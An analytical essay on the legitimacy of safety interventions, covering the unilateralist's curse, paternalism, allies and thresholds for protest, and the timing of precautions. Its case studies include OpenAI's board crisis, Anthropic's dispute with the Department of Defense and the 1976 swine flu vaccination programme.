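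The evidence on acceptance is less encouraging. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports 28 vignette and field experiments that varied the procedure behind a decision. Whether people accepted the decision depended mainly on whether they liked the outcome. The paper concludes that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance by changing their procedures.

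Earlier research may help reconcile these results. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reports that a fair outcome matters more for people's satisfaction with the result, while a fair procedure matters more for their opinion of the institution behind it. If this is also true of safety decisions, a hearing will not make patients accept losing a drug that works for them, but it may stop them from concluding that the regulator has no right to withdraw drugs. Similarly, a hearing for Altman probably would not have made the staff want him gone, but it would have removed one of the better reasons for calling his dismissal a coup.

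The students in the 1990 study who spoke after the goal was set knew that it was final, so the result does not justify holding consultations that an authority intends to ignore. People who discover that a consultation was only for show have a new grievance. It is safer to tell them at the start what they can still change.

### The unilateralist's curse

Consulting others can also improve the decision itself. Suppose five people can each stop a project on their own, and stopping it would be a mistake. If they judge independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring a stop, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. So there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them stops the project. With 20 such people, the chance rises to 88%.

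Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who has overestimated the value most. The agents in their model are unselfish and have no bias towards optimism or pessimism. Each agent's estimate of an initiative's value is the true value, V, plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero.

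Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no greater than x. If the initiative is harmful, meaning V is negative, the chance that a given agent wrongly favours it is p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, p is about 16%. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

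One historical example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse can count for or against a safety intervention. If any of 20 laboratories can release a dangerous technique, the most optimistic one effectively decides for everybody, which is an argument for letting somebody else stop the release. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem occurs in reverse when any member of a group can block an initiative. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* applies this to censorship. If each of several pre-readers can veto a blog post, the most pessimistic reader decides, and the group will block too many good posts. A regulator or safety team that can veto a project alone should therefore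 be wary of its own pessimism.

### How much to consult

The simplest remedy is to require more than one person to agree before anyone acts. In the example with five people, requiring two to agree cuts the chance of a mistaken stop from 41% to 8%, and requiring a majority cuts it to just under 1%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who could each act alone should agree ahead of time to deliberate, vote and abide by the result. Such an agreement is easier to defend later because nobody knew which side it would favour when they made it.

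If consultation is impossible, an actor can still allow for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents judge the initiative's value as if they were the most optimistic person in the group, since that is when their decision matters. In their example, the initiative's true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent acting alone should go ahead if their estimate is above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. Few real decisions come with such numbers, but an actor can at least imagine how the others would vote and go along with the likely majority.

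Bostrom and colleagues sum up one version of this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". A dissenter can keep arguing, and may even be right, but does not act alone.

It is less clear who should have a vote. Counting only the people who are able to act is convenient, but it leaves out everyone else the decision affects. It may also skew the result, because some people who thought the initiative was a bad idea will never have developed the ability to carry it out. Bostrom and colleagues do not settle the question. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took the broader view in the 1970s when it asked a panel of ordinary citizens to consider local DNA research.

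### Where the argument for consulting fails

When a danger is real, consultation can keep a group from acting on it. Suppose a project ought to stop, but the danger is hard to see and each of five people has a 40% chance of missing it. The more of them who must agree to stop the project, the more likely the group is to do nothing.

| People out of five who must favour stopping | Chance of a mistaken stop, if each wrongly favours one 10% of the time | Chance of missing a real danger, if each misses it 40% of the time |
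|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1% |
| 2 | 8% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 32% |

The best rule depends on which mistake would be worse. If a mistaken stop wastes a week's work and a missed danger could kill people, it makes sense to let one person order a stop. Requiring a majority makes sense when stopping would cause large losses or be hard to undo. These figures also leave out the time consultation takes, during which people may be getting hurt.

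The basic form of the unilateralist's curse does not apply when an action requires a majority. At OpenAI, no single director could dismiss Altman. If six directors judge independently and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that a majority of four or more is wrong is only about 0.1%.

However, that figure assumes independent judgements, and people who share their sources make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all five people in the example read the same memo and reach the same conclusion. The chance that at least one of them wrongly stops the project falls from 41% to 10%, but the chance that a majority does so rises from under 1% to 10%, so voting gives no protection. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman had read a memo by the fourth. They also had their own experiences to draw on, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been if all four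 had investigated separately.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the world already has plenty of conformity, and that lone actors have often done much good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would presumably have lost a vote among the people with access to the documents.

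"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives three replies to the objection that lone actors such as Daniel Ellsberg have done good. People may remember the lone actors who turned out well and forget the others. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. And even if lone actors have done more good than harm overall, the reason may be that other pressures, such as deference to authority, made people too reluctant to act alone, and the curse offset some of that reluctance. The last reply also limits the principle, since more conformity would make things worse wherever people are still too reluctant.

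Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. On this view, the curse matters most where there is no later check for mistakes, as with rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong puts future artificial intelligence in all three groups.

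### When people are right to resist

Sometimes the protected people resist because the intervention wrongs them. Mill's *On Liberty*, the classic statement of this objection, allows society to use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. An official may grab someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, since the person does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might collapse but is not certain to, Mill thought the official should give a warning and let the person decide, unless that person is a child or in no state to reflect. This standard is hard to meet because most safety-motivated interventions deal with risks rather than certainties.

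Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, defines paternalism roughly as interfering with people's liberty for reasons that refer only to their own good. He thinks Mill's ban is too absolute. Rational people know they can be ignorant, frightened or weak-willed, so they might agree in advance to some restrictions as a kind of insurance. They would be most likely to agree where a choice is dangerous and irreversible, or where people know about a danger but fail to take it seriously. They would also want limits, so Dworkin places a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and requires them to choose the least restrictive measure that works, even if it costs more.

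Of two patients who want a withdrawn drug back, one may have misunderstood the risks, while the other may understand them and prefer ten good years to twenty painful ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls people weak paternalists if they would override mistakes about facts but not about values. A weak paternalist would correct the first patient and leave the second alone. A regulator that withdraws the drug from everybody cannot make this distinction, so the second patient has a fair complaint even if the withdrawal saves lives overall.

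The complaint of paternalism is much weaker when other people bear the risk. Dworkin contrasts cigarettes with air pollution. Smokers can avoid the harm by not smoking, but people who live near a factory can't avoid breathing its pollution. Research on a dangerous virus is more like the factory. Restricting it is not paternalism towards the people who live near the laboratory, and Mill's harm principle allows it.

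It is also not paternalism to enforce a restriction that people want but cannot achieve separately. Dworkin's example is a legal limit on working hours, which employees may favour even though each would gain by working longer than the rest. Scientists could likewise support a moratorium that binds everyone but refuse to stop alone.

### Safety as a bid for power

People may also resist because they distrust anyone who is gaining power, however good the stated reason. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, makes this argument about the community working to reduce the risks of AI. He calls it "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours like-minded people for jobs and grants, and tries to keep research and models from being released.

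Ngo argues, without accusing anybody of selfishness, that outsiders cannot easily tell sincere motives from convenient ones, so they look at who ends up with more power. He thinks the world has strong defences against attempts to gain power, and cites backlash such as public criticism of billionaire funding and a movement for faster, open-source AI development. He expects struggles over AI to get harder as more people realise that control over it is worth having.

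He recommends more work on informing the public and on preventing anyone from gathering too much power. He cares more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI. In a later addition, he warns people against thinking that it is their job to "ensure" that things go well. This belief leads them to control others, and the resistance they provoke makes them want still more control.

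The argument fits some of what happened at OpenAI. Even if the directors were sincere, the talks about letting Anthropic take over would hardly have reassured anyone who suspected a power grab.

Power-seeking is harder to assess as a general explanation of backlash. Ngo gives reasons why AI safety advocates might seek power more than most other advocacy groups, such as their sense of urgency, but no measurements. His examples also do not establish that power-seeking caused the backlash. Developers who want to publish their models would probably oppose a restriction even if its supporters gained nothing from it.

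Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the essay, and said so. He acknowledges that AI companies also seek power, and that this is a big reason the public distrusts them. This matters for his advice because safety advocates who give up influence may leave more of it to the companies. A later review, posted under the essay, accepts its factual claims but argues that Ngo underestimated how hard it would be to avoid polarisation once AI became a major political issue in the United States. If that is right, even modest and cooperative advocates will face organised opposition.

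The most serious reply is that leaving the developers alone is not a neutral choice, because an AI system or an escaped virus could harm millions of people who have no part in the argument. Those people have not consented to the risk any more than the developers have consented to the restriction.

But this reply justifies restricting the activity without establishing who may restrict it. An elected government has some claim to speak for the people at risk, since the consent Dworkin has in mind depends on a system of elected representatives with limited powers. A company board has a weaker claim, and a group of worried experts has a weaker one still. Their best course is often to persuade someone with a better mandate, if there is time.

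### Checking a claimed mandate

A fair observer who has not yet decided whether an intervention was right could ask:

- Did a written rule give the actor this power before the dispute began, and could the people affected have known about it?
- Would the actor's supporters accept the same power in the hands of somebody they distrust?
- How many people examined the evidence independently, and did any of them have a reason to disagree?
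- Who has more money or power afterwards, and does anything oblige them to give it back?
- If only the people under the restriction were at risk, why was a warning not enough?
- Did those who stood to lose get a hearing, or at least a reason for the lack of one that an outsider would accept?

OpenAI's directors could point to a written rule, but they did not support their decision well with evidence and gave Altman no real hearing. The same questions apply to their opponents. The employees who signed the letter said they were defending the mission, but humanity had not given them a mandate either, and many had a lot of money at stake.

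## Securing allies before the announcement

Anyone who plans to dismiss a leader or halt a project has to decide how many people to tell beforehand. Each person told might warn the target, who can then organise resistance or block the decision. But someone who tells nobody will have no allies ready to defend the decision when it becomes public.

The value of secrecy depends on what the target could do with a warning. A drug company that hears of a planned ban can lobby and sue, but it cannot dismiss the regulator. A chief executive who sits on the board may be able to change its membership before it votes, which is roughly what Sutskever feared at OpenAI. Each additional confidant also makes a leak more likely. If each independently has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 14% with three confidants and 40% with ten.

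### Whom to tell and what to settle first

After the announcement, most people take their cue from somebody they know, such as a head of department or a respected colleague. There is good reason to tell a few of these people in advance, as well as the powerful people who can block the action. If they have already seen the evidence, they can answer questions on the first morning. They may also spot mistakes before the announcement, while there is still time to correct them. But they are often close to the target, and it is a lot to ask them to keep a secret from their own boss.

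An actor who briefs allies after a decision is final but before it is public runs less risk that a leak will stop it. OpenAI's directors signed Altman's dismissal on a Thursday and announced it on the Friday, but gave Microsoft's executives only one minute's notice. A day is probably too short to win over a hostile investor, but it is long enough to hear objections and rewrite a vague statement. Allies will value being consulted weeks ahead more, because they can still influence the decision, but a leak then gives the target weeks to prepare.

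Private assurances are easy to give, and people remember them differently afterwards. An actor can ask for something in writing, such as a statement for the ally to publish or a signed account of what the ally saw. If the ally hesitates, the actor learns that the support may not hold while the plan can still change. Murati, for instance, supplied much of the evidence against Altman but had never promised to defend his dismissal. But documents can leak, and a court may make them public years later.

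The next leader should have agreed to serve and should know why the job is vacant. Approaching outside candidates takes time and raises the risk of a leak. An insider can start at once but may face colleagues who see the promotion as a reward for disloyalty.

Finally, the actor needs to know who could undo the action without having a vote on it, such as an investor, a large customer or a rival willing to hire the staff. At OpenAI, it was Microsoft. These parties are the most dangerous to consult, because they have a motive and the means to interfere. But if one of them is going to defeat the action anyway, the actor is better off finding out before the announcement.

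### Why similar groups can react so differently

It is hard to predict how many allies will be enough, because people watch one another before they commit. In a model the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Someone with a threshold of 0 would sign a protest letter even if no one else had.

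Suppose ten employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 signs first. That signature is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, and the two signatures are enough for the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all ten have signed.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the first person still signs, but nobody is willing to be second, so the letter ends up with one signature. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. Someone who saw only the two letters would think that one group was furious and the other content.

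The model also suggests that the most valuable allies are people who would otherwise join a protest early. If the decision-makers in the original example win over the person with a threshold of 4, who then refuses to sign at all, the letter stops at four signatures. If they win over the person with a threshold of 9 instead, the letter still gets nine. However, nobody knows the thresholds in advance, and many people could not state their own.

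Real groups may be less finely balanced than this. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave can make the result less sensitive to small differences between groups. The stalled letter, for example, would reach two signatures if any of the other nine people signed on impulse, and everybody else would then follow. So where most people would protest if enough others did, winning over one early signer may only delay the protest.

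### Concealed preferences

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. He applied the idea to the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, which surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. People who disliked their governments had kept quiet about it, so each underestimated how many others felt the same. When enough of them protested openly, the pressure reversed, and people who had supported the old governments had reason to hide it.

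People planning an intervention can underestimate or overestimate how much support they have. Staff who have never complained about a leader may still want the leader gone, and a colleague who seems to agree in a private meeting may only be avoiding an argument.

Because people have different thresholds for joining and may conceal their preferences, a near-unanimous letter is weak evidence of what each signer believes. In Granovetter's example, all ten people sign, but only one would have done so alone. The OpenAI employees who signed the letter against the board may have ranged from people who would have signed alone to people who signed only because nearly everyone else had, and the order in which they signed would help tell them apart. The letter was much better evidence that the board could no longer run the company, because a board needs its staff to stay, whatever their reasons for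 threatening to leave.

### The University of Virginia, 2012

Two earlier boards also dismissed a leader and then had to reinstate them. These cases help show how people react when a board removes a leader they like, but not how people weigh a danger, because neither dismissal was about safety.

Teresa Sullivan had been president of the University of Virginia for almost two years when the two most senior members of its governing board demanded her resignation. *College and University Governance* (2013) presents the American Association of University Professors' investigation of the affair. The association had publicly sided with the faculty before it investigated, and the board declined to meet its investigators, so the account may favor Sullivan's supporters.

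Helen Dragas, who chaired the board, spoke to each of the other members separately over several weeks, and the investigators heard that only one disagreed outright. Some of the rest went along because they assumed Dragas knew more than they did. None of them asked for a meeting of the whole board or spoke to Sullivan. Dragas and her deputy, Mark Kington, told the state's governor two days before they confronted Sullivan, and Dragas sought support from three trustees of the business school's foundation. But the leaders of the faculty senate learned of Sullivan's resignation from an email and said they had been "blindsided".

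The email quoted Sullivan as having "a philosophical difference of opinion" with the board. Sullivan told the investigators she had no idea what this referred to, and had agreed to the phrase because the press release had to give some reason. On the day of the email, Dragas told a meeting of deans and vice-presidents that the university faced an "existential threat" and needed bolder leadership. When professors asked for more detail, she said personnel matters were confidential. Eleven days after the announcement, she published a list of ten challenges facing the university. By then the faculty senate had voted no confidence in the board.

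The professors mobilised first, although faculty governance at Virginia had been so weak that departments sometimes had to appoint senators because nobody wanted to stand. Students, alumni, donors and deans followed. About 2,000 people gathered outside a board meeting on 18 June, even though the university was not in session.

The provost, John Simon, changed sides in public. On 14 June he and the chief operating officer had signed a statement, written at Dragas's prompting, that called the board's action "resolute and authoritative". Three days later he told a packed meeting of professors that he was wondering whether his beliefs about higher education were consistent with the board's. The head of the senate thought this speech spurred the vote of no confidence. Dragas got Simon's signature only after the announcement, when he could see how his colleagues felt, and unsurprisingly his support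 didn't last.

The board had no successor ready either. Nine days after the announcement it named a dean as interim president, and three days later he suspended talks about taking the job. The governor then told the board to settle the matter or he would ask all its members to resign. On 26 June it voted unanimously to keep Sullivan.

Almost every board member had gone along with removing the president, and less than three weeks later none voted against keeping her. Some may have changed their minds, but Kuran's account suggests that many may have had no strong view either time and followed whoever was pressing them hardest. Dragas said, "we did the right thing, the wrong way." She kept her seat, and the board changed its rules so that removing a president now takes a two-thirds vote at a meeting of the full board.

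### Market Basket, 2014

In 2014 Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain owned by two feuding branches of the Demoulas family, had 71 stores and 25,000 non-union employees. The chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, was popular for low prices, generous bonuses and a profit-sharing plan. *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015) also describes his resistance to supervision. In 2009 he told the board that his management style was "not to come back to this board to request and ask for permission". But a retired judge had examined his business dealings with relatives and rejected the claim that they were improper.

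In 2013 a shareholder changed sides, which gave control of the board to the branch of the family led by Arthur S. Demoulas. The new board's first attempt to remove his cousin, Arthur T. Demoulas, was known in advance. Before the board met, nearly every store director wrote to warn that dismissing him would badly damage the company, and a supplier started a petition. More than 1,000 supporters stood outside the meeting. The board suspended some of his powers but did not dismiss him that day. The advance warning had caused the first attempt to fail, but it had also shown the board unusually clearly what would happen if it tried again.

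In June 2014 the board dismissed him anyway. Unlike Virginia's board, it had successors ready, and two executives from other companies took over jointly. The board said the new team would enable the company to "maximize its potential", an explanation even less informative than Dragas's. It also used email to dismiss two vice-presidents who had worked there for 55 and 48 years.

WBUR (2014) reported that when staff set a deadline for Demoulas's return, the new executives replied that the decision rested with the board and that the company's direction had not changed. They also promised to keep the bonuses and profit-sharing. The staff were not reassured, and many expected the owners to sell the company and expected higher prices and lower pay to follow.

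On 18 July most of the company's 200 head-office workers, 300 warehouse workers and 65 drivers walked out. These groups made up only about 2% of the workforce, but the stores depended on them for deliveries and soon ran short of food. One limit of Granovetter's model is that it gives everyone equal weight. The company fired eight managers who had led the protests, and about 5,000 workers demonstrated the next day, according to OnLabor. Customers shopped elsewhere and taped their receipts to Market Basket's windows.

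Six weeks after the walkout, shareholders approved a deal in which Demoulas bought a controlling stake and returned as chief executive, according to WBUR's *Arthur T. Demoulas Reinstated As CEO Of Market Basket* (2014). But the board suspended him in May 2025, alleging that he was planning a work stoppage, and dismissed him that September. No walkout on the scale of 2014 followed, so a workforce's loyalty at one time is a poor guide to what it will do a decade later.

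Neither board had won over the people who did the work. Dragas consulted only people above the staff or outside the university, while Market Basket's board heard from its managers and ignored them. Both boards gave reasons that could have applied to almost any dismissal, but better reasons might not have saved either decision. Market Basket's employees believed their pay and conditions depended on Demoulas, so a fuller explanation might only have confirmed their fears. Because both leaders came back, the two cases cannot show how often boards with this little support succeed in removing a leader.

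### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Some safety campaigns have won allies, including one that again concerned control of OpenAI. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control. Opponents saw this as a safety issue because control let the nonprofit put its mission ahead of investors' profits.

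The campaigners had little need for secrecy because OpenAI had already published its plan and could not remove the officials they were appealing to. Those officials were the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both supervise charities and could have gone to court. In April 2025 an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asked them to stop the conversion. Its roughly 30 signers included around ten former OpenAI employees and the AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Twelve former employees also submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and a coalition of California charities lobbied the state's attorney general separately.

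Former staff make good allies in a campaign like this because they know the organisation and it can't fire them. In Granovetter's terms, they have lower thresholds than current staff, meaning that fewer others need to join before they will.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The company said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. It completed a revised restructuring in October, after both had agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new corporation, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model.

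The campaigners did not get everything they wanted. The nonprofit owns only about a quarter of the company, and OpenAI dropped the caps on investors' profits, which would have sent any extraordinary gains to the nonprofit. It is also unclear how much the campaign contributed, because the attorneys general had begun to examine the plan before the open letter appeared and might have demanded the same concessions anyway. The campaign also never had to win over OpenAI's current employees, many of whom stood to gain if the company could raise money more easily.

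### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had supplied the US Department of Defense for some time when the two fell out over a new contract in early 2026. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance within the United States and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement.

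On 26 February the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give way in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He also argued that some surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers, and he offered to help it switch. He disclosed that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would restrict the use of its products in defence work.

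Employees of rival companies sided with Anthropic almost at once. By that afternoon, an open letter by Google and OpenAI staff had more than 200 signatures, some anonymous, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The signers asked the leaders of both companies to refuse the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also sent similar demands to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

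The open letter's signers evidently understood the problem of thresholds. In a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), they wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that its rivals would yield, and that this could work only if "none of us know where the others stand". A public list of names shows each reader how many others have already signed. Anonymous signatures make signing safer, but they probably do less to encourage the next person to sign.

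By March nearly 900 people had signed, according to Nolan (2026), *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. By Axios's figures, that is less than 0.5% of the two companies' combined workforce, although most people at Google's parent company do not work on AI. The signers were making a request of their employers, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 had threatened to leave. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, and Nolan reports that the company seemed to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. At least one OpenAI employee, head of hardware and robotics Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal.

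The administration cancelled Anthropic's contracts and carried out its threat. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company would sue. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, then filed a brief supporting Anthropic and warning of damage to the whole American AI industry. Such support may have helped more in court than with the rival companies' managers. When a federal judge in California temporarily blocked most of the government's measures in March, she noted that numerous outside briefs had described wider harm to the public, including to open discussion of AI safety.

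In August the same judge found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But the government had made a second designation under a different law, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do national-security work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and on 20 November Morse expected the full court to grant the request (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

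The judges were deciding whether the government had punished Anthropic lawfully, not who should set limits on military AI. The number of signatures does not settle that second question either. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, which Nolan took as a veiled criticism of Anthropic. An elected government has a better claim to speak for the public than a company or its competitors' employees. Anthropic's best reply is that a company can normally refuse to supply a service, and that its refusal left the department free to buy elsewhere.

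That freedom also limited what the refusal could achieve. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and gained allies, but by the autumn the Pentagon had stopped using its products and had other suppliers. Google's employees had faced the same problem. In 2018 their protests helped persuade the company not to renew its work analysing drone footage for the military, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance.

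## Choosing when to act

Even a decision-maker with a clear mandate and good allies has to choose when to act. Acting early may prevent the harm completely, but then nobody sees it, and people may reasonably wonder what the precaution was for. People are much easier to persuade after somebody has been hurt, but by then it is too late to prevent that injury.

### Why a sound precaution can look like a mistake

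Suppose a health authority takes a precaution whenever the chance of a disaster is 5%. In about 95 of 100 such cases, no disaster would have happened even without the precaution. If the precaution works, it prevents the other five. The public sees 100 expensive precautions and no disasters, and nobody can tell which five were needed. An official who makes ten of these decisions in a career has a 60% chance of never taking a precaution that was needed.

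A policy of acting on warnings can still be a good one when most of them are false alarms. Acting is better than doing nothing if C < p × e × L, where C is the cost of the precaution, p is the chance of disaster, L is the loss a disaster would cause, and e is the share of that loss the precaution prevents. For example, if the chance of disaster is 5%, a $10 million precaution that fully prevents a $1 billion loss prevents an average of $50 million in losses. It would still be worth taking at 2%, when 49 out of 50 alarms would be false.

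The authority could also wait for clearer signs and pay the $10 million only if the threat turns out to be real. If the delay allows 40% of the loss to occur, waiting costs $20.5 million on average, about twice as much as acting at once. If it allows only 10%, waiting costs $5.5 million on average and is the better choice. The two options cost the same at 19%. So an authority needs to know how fast the damage would grow as well as how likely it is.

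*Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues, 2009) describes the same dilemma in epidemics. Early action means accepting a fairly small but almost certain harm, such as rare vaccine reactions, to avoid a much larger harm that may never come. The harm a vaccine causes is also more visible than the harm it prevents. A patient with a vaccine reaction can appear on television, but a person whom the vaccine saved usually doesn't know it.

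### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a recruit with a respiratory illness at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three other recruits had caught swine flu. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the new virus, but nobody could find it spreading anywhere else.

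*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) gives the fullest account of what the government did next. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote it at the request of a later health secretary and interviewed most of the main participants, though with the benefit of hindsight.

The CDC's expert advisers met on 10 March. Most put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't tell one another their figures. They agreed that manufacturers should produce a vaccine and that the CDC should plan how to give it to people. One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to know what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but he never got an answer.

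David Sencer, the CDC's director, had already discussed stockpiling with his staff and rejected it. The vaccine took two weeks to work, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country sooner than that. A senior colleague also warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

Sencer then wrote a memo asking the government to commit to two decisions at the same time, though their deadlines were very different. The manufacturers needed to know within about two weeks whether to buy the eggs in which they grew the vaccine, but the government could have taken months to decide whether to inject anybody. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. David Mathews, the health secretary, treated it as a certainty and told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", though the odds had been put at 2%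 to 20% only five days earlier.

President Gerald Ford's advisers told him he could not win politically. If no pandemic came, he would look like an alarmist, and if one did, people would say he had not done enough. One adviser thought the memo was "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford refused. On 24 March Ford asked a group of scientists whether they had any objections and offered to hear doubts in private. Nobody spoke up, and one scientist later regretted staying silent. Ford announced the same day that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. That evening CBS reported that some doctors and health officials thought the programme premature but were afraid to say so publicly.

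The cost was not obviously unreasonable. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) asked experts for their estimates and calculated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion. If the chance of an epidemic was 5%, the expected loss was $300 million, over twice what Ford requested. But no vaccination programme prevents the whole loss, and this one depended on people turning up. Schoenbaum and colleagues concluded that, with a 10% chance of an epidemic, vaccinating adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted.

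Disputes over legal liability helped delay the first injections until 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic. The county suspended vaccination, and nine states followed. A CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after a vaccination. Officials had expected such deaths but had not warned the public, because they feared fewer people would get vaccinated.

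Ford and his family got their shots on television, and vaccination soon resumed. The number of people vaccinated each week rose from 2.4 million during the Pittsburgh scare to 6.4 million in mid-November, then fell to 2.3 million a month later. By then, only one more person had caught swine flu without direct contact with pigs.

In late November a health official in Minnesota reported vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis. The CDC surveyed neurologists and found signs of a higher risk among vaccinated people. Officials could not describe this risk on a consent form until they had measured it, so they suspended the programme on 16 December. Early estimates put the risk at about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the risk without vaccination, and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. Among the 40 million people vaccinated, that meant about 380 cases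 and 20 deaths. Few people would have worried about such a risk during a pandemic like that of 1918, but no swine flu was circulating. When regulators paused Covid vaccines in 2021, people could see the disease the vaccines were meant to prevent.

Most of the people the programme was meant to protect skipped the vaccine rather than protest against it. The 40 million who were vaccinated were fewer than a third of American adults, but twice as many people as had ever had flu shots in one season. Some small states vaccinated 80% of their adults and others no more than 10%. Fear of the vaccine does not explain these differences very well, since Pittsburgh, where the three people died, reached 43% and Philadelphia only 23%. Neustadt and Fineberg suspected that local health officials' belief in the threat mattered more, but admitted they had too little evidence to be sure.

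The CDC lost more standing with journalists, doctors and politicians. Harry Schwartz called the programme a "fiasco" in *The New York Times*, and the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, replaced Sencer in February 1977.

Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that the government should have made the vaccine at once but waited to use it until a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Sceptical state officials told them they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of such an outbreak. With a trigger, the absence of swine flu would have been a reason to keep the vaccine in storage, and no one would have developed Guillain-Barré syndrome from a vaccine that was not needed. But nobody knew whether two months would be fast enough. In the earlier example, waiting was the better choice only if it let through less than 19% of the loss.

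The World Health Organization recommended a policy of "wait and see" after the same outbreak, which looks wiser in retrospect. But *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) attributes that decision to limits on how much vaccine its member states could produce.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

A false alarm does more damage if it makes people ignore the next warning. American tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on this, because there are many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. False alarms are expensive even when nobody is hurt. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004, Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, worth $2.7 billion.

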